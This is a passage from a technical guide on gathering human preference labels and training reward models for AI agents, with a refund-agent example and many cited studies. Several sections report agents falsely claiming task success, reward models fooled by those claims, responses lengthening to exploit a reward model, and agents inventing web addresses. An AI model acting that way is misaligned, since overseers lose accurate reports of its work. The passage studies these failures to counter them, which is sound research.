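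Raters also differ in demographic traits such as age, gender, education and income. These traits are hard to balance even in data that records them, and few public preference datasets record them in any detail. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) pairs people's ratings of chat replies with a survey about themselves. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to draw a panel from PRISM that matched American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They allowed each group's share to miss its target by up to a tenth, so a group that makes up 20% of the population could make up 18% to 22% of the panel. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 people.

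Even that panel matches only one trait at a time. It can have the right shares of older people and people without a degree, but contain no older people without a degree. It also includes raters from several countries, because Sana and colleagues set no quota for where people lived.

A rater's profession, skill and relation to the product matter more for an agent than for a general chatbot. A software engineer and an accountant may disagree about whether a coding agent should ask before it changes a file. A skilled rater will notice that the agent promised a refund it never issued. A customer, an employee and a paid outsider can want different things from the same conversation, even if they share every demographic trait.

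The last dimension is the number of people, which a headcount can overstate. A standard way to adjust for unequal workloads is the effective number of raters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here *s* is the share of all judgements that rater *i* supplied. If 100 people each supply 1%, the effective number is 100. For WebGPT, the five busiest of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data. Even if those five contributed equally to their half and the other 51 contributed equally to theirs, the effective number would be only 18. LMArena has the same problem on a different scale. About 30% of its released votes came after an earlier vote in the same session, which normally means the same visitor, and at least one session contained 118 votes.

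### How much groups of raters differ

Disagreement within a single pool gives a baseline. InstructGPT's contractors, who were selected for agreement with the researchers, agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If every comparison divided the contractors in the same proportion, 73% agreement would mean an 84 to 16 split. Neither this rate nor a Bradley-Terry score shows whether the 16% are the same people each time. InstructGPT's data could not settle this because OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

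A difference between groups matters when it exceeds the differences within them. *WebGPT* reports that the researchers agreed with the contractors 74% of the time and that the contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. The contractors thus disagreed with the researchers no more than with one another. But the team had trained these contractors, checked their work and monitored their agreement with the researchers, so the result is evidence that a team can extend its standards to contractors and does not show how unselected people would have judged.

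The founders of LMArena compared visitors' votes with the judgments of more careful raters. They took random samples of 160 votes comparing GPT-4-Turbo with a weaker model, and asked two experts to judge the same answers without seeing the models' names.

| Weaker model | Visitors agreed with each expert | Experts agreed with each other | Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo | Experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo |
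|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 73% and 78% | 90% | 81% | 89% and 87% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% | 76% | 83% and 89% |

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the opponent, the difference between the groups was small, and one expert agreed with the visitors more often than with the other expert. With Llama-2-13B, the experts agreed with each other much more than with the visitors. The founders attribute most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

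The experts were Berkeley graduate students who were told to check facts with a search engine and who spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Their extra care may explain as much of the gap as their expertise does. If so, a team could narrow it by giving ordinary raters more time and better tools.

Visitors and experts all preferred GPT-4-Turbo overall, so the choice of raters would have changed only the size of its win. That size affects the rewards a reward model learns. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an 81% preference gives a reward gap of about 1.5 and an 89% preference a gap of about 2.1.

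In HelpSteer3, raters from two vendors differed in how strongly they expressed a preference. Raters from Scale AI mostly called one reply "better", while those from Translated clustered near the middle of the scale, at "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, but they also note that the multilingual prompts came from an older source and may have been easier. The older dataset HelpSteer2 supports the explanation about prompts, because it drew on the same source and its ratings also cluster near the middle. The languages differed too, so the contrast does not establish a cultural difference. A team that hires two vendors should give both some of the same tasks, to separate the effect of the vendor from the effect of the tasks.

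Almost all of these measurements concern chat replies. *WebGPT* studies the system closest to an agent, but it compares researchers with contractors the researchers had trained. None of these studies had customers and employees judge the same agent trajectories, so the shop can't use them to predict how much its two groups will disagree. The gap could be smaller than in chat, because code has already removed the attempts that broke a rule, or larger, because a hurried rater can miss more in a long trajectory.

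Before it signs a contract, the shop can run a pilot to measure the gap. It would show 100 pairs of support conversations that passed the code checks to managers, support staff, customers and contractors, with two people from each group judging every pair. If contractors agree with customers about tone as often as customers agree with one another, contractors can probably judge tone in customers' place. If they agree much less often, the shop should pay for customers' time. With 100 pairs, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the pilot will detect a gap as large as the one between the experts and visitors who judged Llama-2-13B, but not a gap of three points.

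## Collecting comparisons of agent behaviour

Once a team knows whose judgement it wants, it has to design a task those people can do well in a few minutes. Trajectories can be long, so the team must first decide how much of one to show a rater.

### What to compare

The smallest unit that people can judge is a single step. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), people read a conversation and said whether the agent should answer at once or call a tool for fresh information. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people labelled each of 2,264 actions by computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing. Such judgements are quick and show where an agent went wrong, but good steps do not always lead to a good result. The refund agent, for example, could look up the right order and quote the right rule but never issue the refund. *CUARewardBench* (2025) therefore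 labels bad actions within successful trajectories and good actions within failed ones.

Raters can instead compare only what the agent delivers. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people who submitted their own data and question and received two complete analyses. This is close to how a customer would judge an agent, but a customer cannot tell whether the agent also changed somebody else's order while doing the task.

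In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, raters compared pairs of written plans for repairing damage an agent had already done. They compared plans because labelling full trajectories would have cost too much. However, a good plan can fail when the agent carries it out, so for the final evaluation 30 other raters watched paired videos of complete trajectories.

A team can also collect feedback at more than one level. In *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), raters vote between two research reports and can also give a thumbs up or down to each step and to highlighted passages.

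In support conversations such as the kettle case, two attempts diverge as soon as the simulated customer answers differently, and a rater may then favour the attempt with the politer customer. The shop can avoid this by asking raters to compare two possible next messages in the same conversation. Raters can judge tone this way, but they will miss faults that build up slowly, such as asking for the order number, the photo and the address in three separate messages. To catch those, they can also compare a smaller set of whole conversations.

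### What the rater sees

In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), people submitted web tasks, watched an animation of two agents attempting them, read the agents' logs and voted. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first of five models on 109 votes, although it was the only one that could not see screenshots. In a follow-up test of 80 tasks on the BBC's website, R1 never detected the privacy banner covering part of the page, yet it marked its tasks complete more often than any other model. The ranking rests on few votes, and the researchers did not test whether R1's false reports of success won it votes. Still, a rater who relies on an agent's own account of its work will tend to reward confident ones.

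The shop should therefore show raters evidence from a source other than the agent, such as a short list of database changes beneath each conversation. The video raters in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* also had to write down what each agent had completed, ignoring failed attempts, before they chose. Writing this down slows raters but makes it harder for them to skim.

Good presentation can distract raters from the substance. Sun and colleagues had three language models judge 500 of their comparisons. In 37 of these, the models agreed that one report had better charts and the other a more correct analysis. Human voters chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of those cases. With so few cases, that rate is hard to distinguish from chance, and the correctness ratings came from the models. The result still supports checking facts with code or specialists before general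 raters see a pair.

The interface should also hide the models' names, as LMArena does, and put the attempts in random order, as Sun and colleagues did.

### Criteria and answer options

The harm-recovery researchers asked twenty people to compare pairs of plans and explain what they liked and disliked, then sorted the explanations into eight criteria, including thoroughness, focus, speed and respect for the user's choices. Another 230 people scored both plans in a pair from 1 to 5 on each criterion and said which plan they would want if the harm had happened to them.

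With the other scores held constant, one extra point for speed raised the odds of choosing a plan by 29%, and one for focus raised them by 28%, but one for thoroughness lowered them by 27%. A team that had told raters to prefer the more thorough plan would have trained its agent against what these people wanted. Teams can catch this kind of mistake by collecting an overall choice alongside the criterion scores.

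Instructions for raters usually need several drafts. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) labelled the methods that people and agents used on a computer, and revised its instructions after each set of disagreements until the labels matched well. The guidelines in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) separate three questions that raters easily mix up: whether the task was valid enough to judge, whether its division into milestones was right, and what each step achieved. A reviewer scores each trajectory without seeing the first rater's scores, then compares the two sets.

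For the refund agent, "Which reply would you rather receive?" is a clearer question than "Which reply is better?", because with the second, raters have to guess whether to consider the cost to the shop.

The answer options matter too. When Anupam and colleagues had new raters rejudge 25 of their tasks, the raters agreed with one another 57.6% of the time, or 83% when ties were left out. They disagreed more about how large a difference deserved a vote than about which agent was better. A tie option spares raters from inventing a preference, but the basic Bradley-Terry formula doesn't handle ties, so the team must decide beforehand whether to drop them or count each one as half a win for each agent.

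### How many raters, and how to read their agreement

With a fixed budget, a team can collect one judgement on many pairs or several judgements on fewer. A common compromise is to have a second person judge a sample. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students judged whether computer-use agents had finished their tasks. A second student labelled 30% of the trajectories from three of the agents, and a third settled any disagreement. A tiebreaker makes sense for a factual question, such as whether an agent paid a refund. On a question of tone, it would hide disagreement among the raters, so the team should keep every vote.

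The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, a simpler form of the weighted kappa reported for HelpSteer3:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. If raters choose A and B equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would give a kappa of 0.46. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are related measures that allow more than two raters.

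Kappa depends on how varied the raters' verdicts are. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, raters agreed on 98.6% of one agent's trajectories and 97.7% of another's, yet kappa was lower for the first agent, at 0.86 against 0.88. Most of the first agent's trajectories had the same verdict, so chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. A team should therefore report percentage agreement as well as kappa.

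| What people judged | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent finish the task? | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Is this action off task, and in what way? | *When Actions Go Off-Task* | Fleiss' kappa 0.84 |
| Should the agent answer now or call a tool? | *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* | Alpha 0.86 |
| Which recovery plan would you want? | *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* | Kappa 0.15 |

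The harm-recovery figure comes from 130 of the study's 1,130 pairs, which two people judged independently. If the choices split evenly between A and B, a kappa of 0.15 means the two people agreed on 57.5% of these pairs. With 130 pairs, the margin of error on kappa is then about 0.17 either way, so the true value could be close to zero.

Low agreement has several possible causes. Raters may be careless, they may interpret the criteria differently, the two plans may be so alike that the choice hardly matters, or raters may want different things. The researchers favour the last explanation because recovery involves trade-offs, such as speed against consulting the user, that have no single right answer. That is plausible, but they compared raters only with each other and did not check whether each rater would make the same choice again, so they cannot separate real disagreement from noise.

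The later success of their reward model does not settle the matter either. The researchers trained it on these pairs and used it to pick the best of ten plans for each task, without any reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the resulting trajectories to those of the same agent without a plan an estimated 67% of the time. But a language model that picked plans using only the written criteria reached 61%, and the difference was within the margin of error.

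### Airbnb's check against what raters did

One way to catch careless labels is to compare them with the rater's own actions. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that does this. The system is simpler than the refund agent because the model finds relevant documents and drafts replies, but support staff decide what to send.

Forty US support staff annotated more than 5,000 live cases while answering customers by message. For each case, the model offered two replies in random order, and the staff member worked through four steps:

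1. Choose the preferred reply and say whether it is slightly better, better or significantly better.
2. Say whether they would use it, and why.
3. Mark which of the documents behind it were relevant.
4. Add any document or policy that the model had missed.

A human expert and a language model then checked these labels against the reply the customer received. Preferring reply A but sending reply B counted as a conflict, as did marking a policy irrelevant and then relying on it.

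The preference labels scored 0.832 on this check, compared with 0.635 under Airbnb's earlier method, in which people used spreadsheets to annotate old logs and simulated cases. For document relevance, the score rose from 0.436 to 0.923. These figures measure whether labels fit the replies that staff sent, not whether two staff members would agree, so they are not comparable with the kappa of 0.15.

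The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In a later test of about 2,000 cases with the live tool, preference labels scored only about 67%. That test compared labelling during the conversation with labelling after the reply was sent. The timing made no real difference to preferences, but staff who labelled during the conversation were better at identifying missing documents (76.5% against 63.9%). A busy support team can therefore collect preference labels after replying to the customer.

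Airbnb trained its reply model on the labels with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. ORPO uses no reward model or reinforcement learning, so this is RLHF only in the loose sense. Human annotators preferred the new model's replies in 60.12% of comparisons and the old model's in 33.32%, with no preference in the rest.

A separate experiment tested which labels to train on. "Helpfulness" here combines the scores of two models, and "citation accuracy" is the overlap between the documents the model cited and those a person cited.

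| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Replies that staff called better or significantly better | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| The same, filtered by whether staff adopted the reply | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone made replies more appealing but less well sourced. The filter reversed the loss in citation accuracy but kept only a third of the gain in helpfulness. Perhaps staff take more care over a reply they are about to send than over one they are only grading. The helpfulness scores need some caution because one of the two scoring models was also trained on staff preferences, so it gives higher scores to the qualities the training aimed to produce.

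The raters were staff rather than customers, and Zhao and colleagues leave customer satisfaction to future work. The same data raised helpfulness from 0.38 to 0.61 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but only from 0.63 to 0.64 for one with 70 billion.

### Checking raters against themselves

Most teams can ask their raters the same question twice, though they cannot observe what the raters would do with a reply. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should repeat questions in this way before deciding how to combine different people's preferences, because some answers may not reflect a preference. Survey researchers have known for decades that people give opinions on matters they have never considered, and that rewording a question can change the answer.

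The researchers searched two existing datasets for cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, one rater gave an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across PluriHarms prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

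Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters were also more lenient, by 13 points on average, so their errors did not cancel out.

The new verdicts are not necessarily the right ones. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale itself. Removing raters also removes any real views they held. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Their data are scores of single prompts and chat replies, and direct comparisons of agent behaviour could be either more stable or less stable.

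### Fatigue and working conditions

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stress and distressing material may also shift what a rater rewards, for instance towards replies that offer immediate comfort. If a share *f* of the labels comes from raters affected in this way, and each is more likely to choose the comforting reply by *δ*, that reply's share of all labels rises by *fδ*. With *f* at 20% and *δ* at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47.

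More labels would not remove this shift. The fitted reward gap would be only 0.12, but with a β of 0.1 in the RLHF objective, it would multiply the odds of the comforting reply by about 3.3.

Shared conditions also lower the effective number of raters, even when everyone judges equally many pairs. If raters work in groups of *n* and the correlation between judgements within a group is *ρ*, the effective number is the headcount divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

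Nobody has yet tested this proposal on RLHF raters. The numbers above are illustrations, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators. The pilot that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan would analyse text from published models. It could validate their measures of writing style, but it could not show that tired or distressed raters caused any patterns it found. Zhao and colleagues name fatigue as a risk of prolonged annotation at Airbnb, where staff labelled about 11 cases a day on top of their usual work. Their study was too short to measure it.

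A team can run its own test with little extra work by recording when each judgement was made and placing the same pairs at the start of some shifts and the end of others. If choices drift over a shift, the team should shorten the shifts.

### Tests to build into the collection

Most checks cost only a few extra judgements, provided the team plans them before collection starts.

| Test | How to run it for the refund agent | What a failure suggests |
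|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair | Show a rater the same pair a week later | Carelessness or no settled preference |
| Swapped order | Repeat a pair with left and right exchanged | A habit of choosing one side |
| Reworded question | Ask the same thing in different words | A choice that depends on the wording |
| Obvious pair | Set a sensible reply against one about another customer's order | Not reading |
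| Minimum time | Flag votes made faster than anyone could read | Not reading |
| Shared pair | Give the pair to a second rater | Error, unclear criteria or real disagreement |

The team learns most by comparing the results from repeated and shared pairs. If raters match their own earlier choices 90% of the time but one another's only 60% of the time, they have different preferences or understand the question differently. If both figures are near 60%, the labels are mostly noise.

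*RSI Arena* (2026), a site where visitors compare models, counted a vote only if the visitor had had time to read both answers. In its second stage, 1,319 of 1,444 votes qualified, and voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings persisted even among people who passed such simple checks.

Consistency tests have a limitation as well, because they can't detect a rater who misreads a criterion the same way every time, such as by always taking "helpful" to mean "kind". The team therefore has to ask some raters to explain their choices, which is also the quickest way to find a badly worded criterion.

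### What a small collection costs

Suppose the shop wants 1,000 preference pairs, slightly fewer than the harm-recovery study used to train its reward model. A second person judges 200 of them, and the original raters see 100 again, half with the sides swapped, for a total of 1,300 judgements. Ten raters also spend two hours each on training and practice. If raters earn 20 dollars an hour, as in the harm-recovery study, the total cost depends mainly on how long each judgement takes.

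| Minutes per judgement | Rater hours, including training | Rater pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 128 | $2,570 |
| 10 | 237 | $4,730 |
| 25 | 562 | $11,230 |

Five minutes might be enough to compare two possible next messages. WebGPT's contractors took about ten minutes to compare two researched answers, and labelling a single computer-use trace took about 25 minutes in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*. These figures leave out the platform's fee and the team's own time for writing instructions and reviewing disagreements. Benchmark-quality labels take far more time, with three-way annotation and review for *OSReward* (2026) taking roughly 800 hours.

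A pilot should measure the mean time per judgement rather than the median, because the mean determines the labelling cost. Airbnb's staff took a median of 1.3 minutes to state a preference but a mean of 4.0, because a few cases took very long. They were quick partly because they already knew the case. If five of the shop's support staff each labelled 11 cases a day, as Airbnb's did, they would finish the 1,300 judgements in about five working weeks.

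## Turning human judgements into a training signal

The shop's 1,000 preference pairs cover only attempts that raters have seen, and reinforcement learning keeps producing new attempts. One of NVIDIA's RLHF runs needed scores for 2,048 responses at every training step. A team can extend its raters' judgements to new attempts by training a reward model, which either outputs a number directly or writes an assessment first. It can also skip the reward model and train the agent directly on pairs of alternative actions.

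### Fitting a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model, such as InstructGPT's, gives each attempt a single number. Training lowers this loss on each preference pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{+} - r_{-})$$

Here *r₊* is the score of the attempt that the rater preferred and *r₋* is the score of the other. The loss is small when the Bradley-Terry formula gives the rater's choice a high probability. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the preferred attempt leads by 3, the loss is 0.05, and if it trails by 3, the loss is 3.05.

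Training widens the gap between the two attempts' scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected attempt. That probability is 5% when the preferred attempt scores 3 points higher and 95% when it scores 3 points lower. Pairs the model already predicts well therefore barely change it, while a careless label on an obvious pair changes it strongly in the wrong direction.

The loss stays the same for trajectories, but the input changes a good deal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, gave every reward model they tested the tool descriptions, the conversation, the agent's reasoning and each tool call with its result. A model given only the closing message can't detect that a fluent answer contradicts what a tool returned. The fuller inputs are long. Trajectories in the paper's hardest group of multi-turn tasks average about 6,500 tokens, the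 word fragments that language models process.

A single label now also covers a dozen decisions. Suppose raters prefer the refund attempt that asked for the photo more kindly, but that attempt also used fewer lookups. The loss can't show which difference mattered. Only more pairs in which kindness and the number of lookups vary separately can show that. A label is also more informative when the two attempts share most of their trajectory, because fewer differences could explain the preference.

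### NVIDIA's generative reward model

For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA built its generative reward model from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained it on HelpSteer3, LMArena votes cleared for commercial use, and newer preference data. NVIDIA also gives the reward model written principles to steer its judgements on subjects such as safety.

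NVIDIA had worked out the method on a smaller model of the same family. There, the reward model read a conversation, the latest request and two replies, and wrote down their strengths and weaknesses. It then gave each reply a helpfulness score *h* from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking *k*, from 1 (the first reply is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it with GRPO, and its reward depended on how close these numbers came to the human labels, marked here with asterisks:

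$$R = -10F - |h_1 - h_1^*| - |h_2 - h_2^*| - |k - k^*|$$

*F* is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the labels are 4, 2 and a ranking of 2, an output of 5, 2 and a ranking of 1 receives a reward of −2. Nobody has to write example assessments for this training, because only the numbers are compared with the labels. The reward therefore does not depend on whether the written reasons are true.

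During RLHF, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16. Each response was shown first in one comparison and second in another, which reduces the effect of order. Its reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores. When two responses tied on helpfulness, the ranking was used to adjust their scores. For example, if both scored 4 and the ranking was 2, the first response's score rose to 5.5 and the second's fell to 2.5.

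Responses then grew quickly, mostly in the private reasoning, which the reward model never saw because it judged only the final answer. NVIDIA added two corrections, each applied separately to the reasoning and to the answer. The first compares lengths within the group of 16:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

The first correction subtracts the group's average *w*, which is higher for shorter responses, from each response's *w* and adds half the difference to that response's reward. For three responses of 400, 600 and 800 tokens, the adjustments are +0.25, 0 and −0.25. The second correction adds another 0.5 to the shortest response's reward, but only if its quality score is in the group's top fifth. Verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

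The first correction has a weakness. Its formula uses only relative position, so answers of 400, 401 and 402 tokens would get the same three adjustments. Mehta and Chen describe a narrower penalty in Surge's training on complex written requests. A response lost up to 0.25 only if it ran past 32,768 tokens and scored no better than its group's average, so a long answer that scored above the average kept its full reward. The shop would also need to apply any length correction after its code checks, since an agent that never asks for the photo has shorter conversations.

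### Credit for one wrong tool call

Any of these models can give an outcome reward, which is one score for the finished trajectory, or a step reward, which scores each action. Developers call a model that gives step rewards a process reward model. *CUARewardBench* defines a correct step as one that makes the task more likely to succeed.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the kettle case and six succeed. In one failure, the agent swaps two digits of the order number, finds an old order for a toaster, reads that refunds end after thirty days, and politely refuses the refund. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, GRPO's normalisation gives each success a credit of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The chances of success below are invented for illustration.

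| Action in the failed attempt | Chance of success afterwards | Credit from an outcome reward | Credit from step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the order number | 75% | −1.73 | 0 |
| Looks up the wrong order | 25% | −1.73 | −0.50 |
| Reads the refund rules | 25% | −1.73 | 0 |
| Refuses the refund | 0% | −1.73 | −0.25 |

The six successful attempts probably began with the same opening question as the two failures, so the question's total credit of +3.46 from the successes offsets the −3.46 from the failures. Credit for any action common to all eight attempts roughly cancels in this way, while the wrong lookup is still penalised. Comparing many attempts therefore eventually identifies the mistake, even though the outcome reward seems unfair to the opening question in a single failed attempt.

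Outcome rewards do worse when the agent recovers from its mistake. If it notices that the toaster is the wrong order, looks up the right one and pays the refund, the attempt succeeds, and the wrong lookup gets the same positive credit as every other step. Step rewards would still subtract 0.50 for the mistake and then add 0.50 for the correction.

Exact step rewards would be better, but nobody knows the true chance of success from each step. A team can estimate it by running many attempts from every step, which takes a lot of compute, or by asking a model, which is unreliable. In *CUARewardBench*, the best single model judged 82% of whole trajectories correctly but only 68% of steps. Judges that saw the trajectory only up to the step in question were more lenient, because some harmful actions look reasonable until their consequences appear.

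Code can identify some wrong calls without a model to judge each step. In Surge's simulated company, an attempt that caused an unrequested side effect earned 0.25*c* − 0.25, where *c* is the share of required criteria it met. An agent that handled the kettle perfectly but also edited another customer's order would earn 0, and one that made the same edit but met only half the criteria would earn −0.125. The penalty still applies to the whole trajectory rather than to the wrong call.

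### How well reward models judge agents

Four benchmarks measure this, and they differ in how the right answers were decided. For *OSReward* and *CUARewardBench*, people labelled the work of agents that operate computers. For Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues relied mainly on a panel of models. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trains a family of reward models called ToolRM and tests them on the fourth benchmark, which consists of pairs of tool calls that code had marked right or wrong.

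| Source | What the model judges | Who set the right answers | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSReward* | 1,019 trajectories, success or failure | People | 89.7% |
| *OSReward*, hard subset | 284 of these trajectories | People | 69.7% |
| *CUARewardBench* | 272 trajectories | People | 82.0% |
| *CUARewardBench*, steps | 346 actions | People | 67.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,171 pairs of trajectories | Models, with a human audit of 291 pairs | 70.0% |
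| Li and colleagues | 2,983 pairs of tool-call responses | Code and reference answers | 71.9% |

*OSReward* is the newest and has the most careful labels. Three people labelled each trajectory independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. *OSReward* tested 27 models released up to mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 89.7%, close to the 90% that the paper describes as a common working threshold for a training reward. Labs have released stronger models since, so today's best judges may well exceed 90%. The hard subset is 70% failures and consists mostly of trajectories that the human labellers disagreed on. A judge that always answered "failure" would therefore match the leader's 69.7% on this subset without recognising any successes.

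In two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task, often because the agent had claimed success in its closing text. They relied mostly on the agent's own account. When the researchers removed the agent's written reasoning and actions from the input, 22.7% of verdicts changed, while changes to the screenshots affected only 5 to 7%.

A lenient judge does more harm when the agent is weak. As a judge, Kimi-K2.5, an open model, accepted 95.5% of successful attempts and 20.8% of failed ones. At those rates, if half of an agent's attempts succeed, 18% of the rewarded attempts are failures. If only a tenth succeed, the share is 66%, so most of the reward goes to behaviour the team wants to remove.

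A majority vote of the top three judges scored only about one point higher than the best single judge, because the three tended to fail on the same trajectories. *CUARewardBench* also tried a stricter rule, which gave a verdict only when three judge configurations agreed. Positive verdicts were right 89.8% of the time and negative ones 93.3%, but the published rates imply that about a third of trajectories got no verdict. A team can use this rule to filter training data, but *CUARewardBench* did not test it in reinforcement learning, where dropping the hardest third of attempts could bias what the agent learns.

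Cost is the other obstacle. Judging the full *OSReward* set with Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or ten cents a trajectory, so a training step with 2,048 attempts would cost roughly $200. The researchers therefore trained two smaller open judges, called OS-Shepherd, on nearly 100,000 judgements from strong models, keeping only trajectories on which those models largely agreed. The larger judge scored 85.6% on the full set and 62.7% on the hard one, and cost at most a thirtieth as much as the frontier models. Because no person labelled its training data, it may have learned mistakes that the strong models share.

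Plan-RewardBench is closer to the refund agent, because its agents call tools and converse in text. Three models scored each trajectory, and a further model check had to confirm the preferred one. In the human audit, agreement between pairs of annotators had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.86. This suggests that people can agree on which trajectory in a pair is better, but it does not measure how often they agree with the models' labels.

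The failures that Wang and colleagues describe would all matter to the shop. If a customer first wants a refund and then asks for a replacement, weak judges tend to reward an agent that completes the original plan. Judges often prefer an agent that makes unnecessary tool calls to one that answers directly. They also give credit for retrying a failed call, even when the agent repeats it unchanged. Accuracy held up on inputs below 4,000 tokens, but several judges did worse than chance on inputs above 32,000. Accuracy fell most steeply for judges that read both trajectories at once, probably because they had twice as much to read. Inputs in the dataset are short on average, so the longest ones must be rare and the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain.

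Both 8-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that Amazon found unreliable on agentic prompts, scored about 66% on Plan-RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%.

Li and colleagues trained ToolRM using rules instead of human raters. They had five models propose the next response in recorded tasks and compared each proposed tool call with a reference. If the reference refunds 40 dollars on order 4711 and the proposal refunds 45 dollars on the same order, one of two arguments matches and the score is 0.5. A response with the wrong number of calls scores 0, even if the only error is a harmless extra call. Pairs of responses with different scores became the training data.

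When the researchers first trained a model to predict these scores directly, it only reproduced their distribution. Training on 30,000 pairs worked better and raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 57.6% to 71.9%, ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet at 64.2%. This model is a lightweight substitute for a verifier. It predicts whether a call resembles the reference and does not measure customer preferences.

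NVIDIA chose a generative model because several studies had found that such models generalise better and are harder to exploit. The evidence on agents is less clear. On Plan-RewardBench, the best scalar model scored 69.2%, less than a point behind the leader. On the tool-call benchmark, a scalar model with 7 billion parameters scored 71.2% without any training on ToolRM's data. But that benchmark counts a generative judge's answer only if it is right with the responses in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% for a generative judge and 50% for a scalar model. A small team can reasonably start with a scalar model, which is cheaper to run, and switch if it fails on the team's own trajectories.

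### Training on alternative actions

A team that knows which decision its agent gets wrong may not need a reward model. It can save the trajectory up to that decision, collect two alternative actions from that point, and use DPO to train the policy to prefer the better one. Both actions follow the same history, so the label applies to the decision itself.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, used this method at the information company Thomson Reuters for an agent that writes research reports. The agent plans, searches, condenses what it finds and writes the report. The team took recorded trajectories, stopped at one of these model calls, and had several open models continue from there. It then chose the better continuation in one of three ways:

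- For plans and searches, whose quality it could not score reliably, it preferred the output of the model that did better on research tasks overall.
- For summaries and reports, a judge checked each claim against the sources, and the team dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10.
- Where the agent had to search first, code preferred any output that called a search tool over one that answered from memory. Such answers typically cited seven invented web addresses.

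Chen and colleagues evaluated the trained model with reward@*k*, the best reward to expect from *k* attempts at a task. The model had also been through an earlier round of DPO on general and professional questions. On tasks held out from both rounds, it beat the version from before either round at every *k* they tried. Its best reward also kept rising with more attempts, which means it had not collapsed onto a few answers. The test covers both rounds together, so the contribution of the decision-point pairs is unknown. Human experts wrote the research questions and rubrics, but no rater chose between the actions.

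In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added a check on whether the decision mattered. They collected failed attempts by an 8-billion-parameter research agent and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose five alternative actions at each step. Claude also scored the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. If the agent's action scored below 0.45 and an alternative scored above 0.65, the agent continued on its own from the alternative. The two actions entered the training data as a pair only if the agent then finished the task correctly.

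| Training method | Pairs | Accuracy on 103 research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 35.9% |
| DPO on whole trajectories | Not reported | 38.9% |
| DPO on every step, scored by a model | Not reported | 38.9% |
| Decision points chosen by the model's scores alone | 4,126 | 43.6% |
| Decision points that passed the check | 671 | 49.5% |

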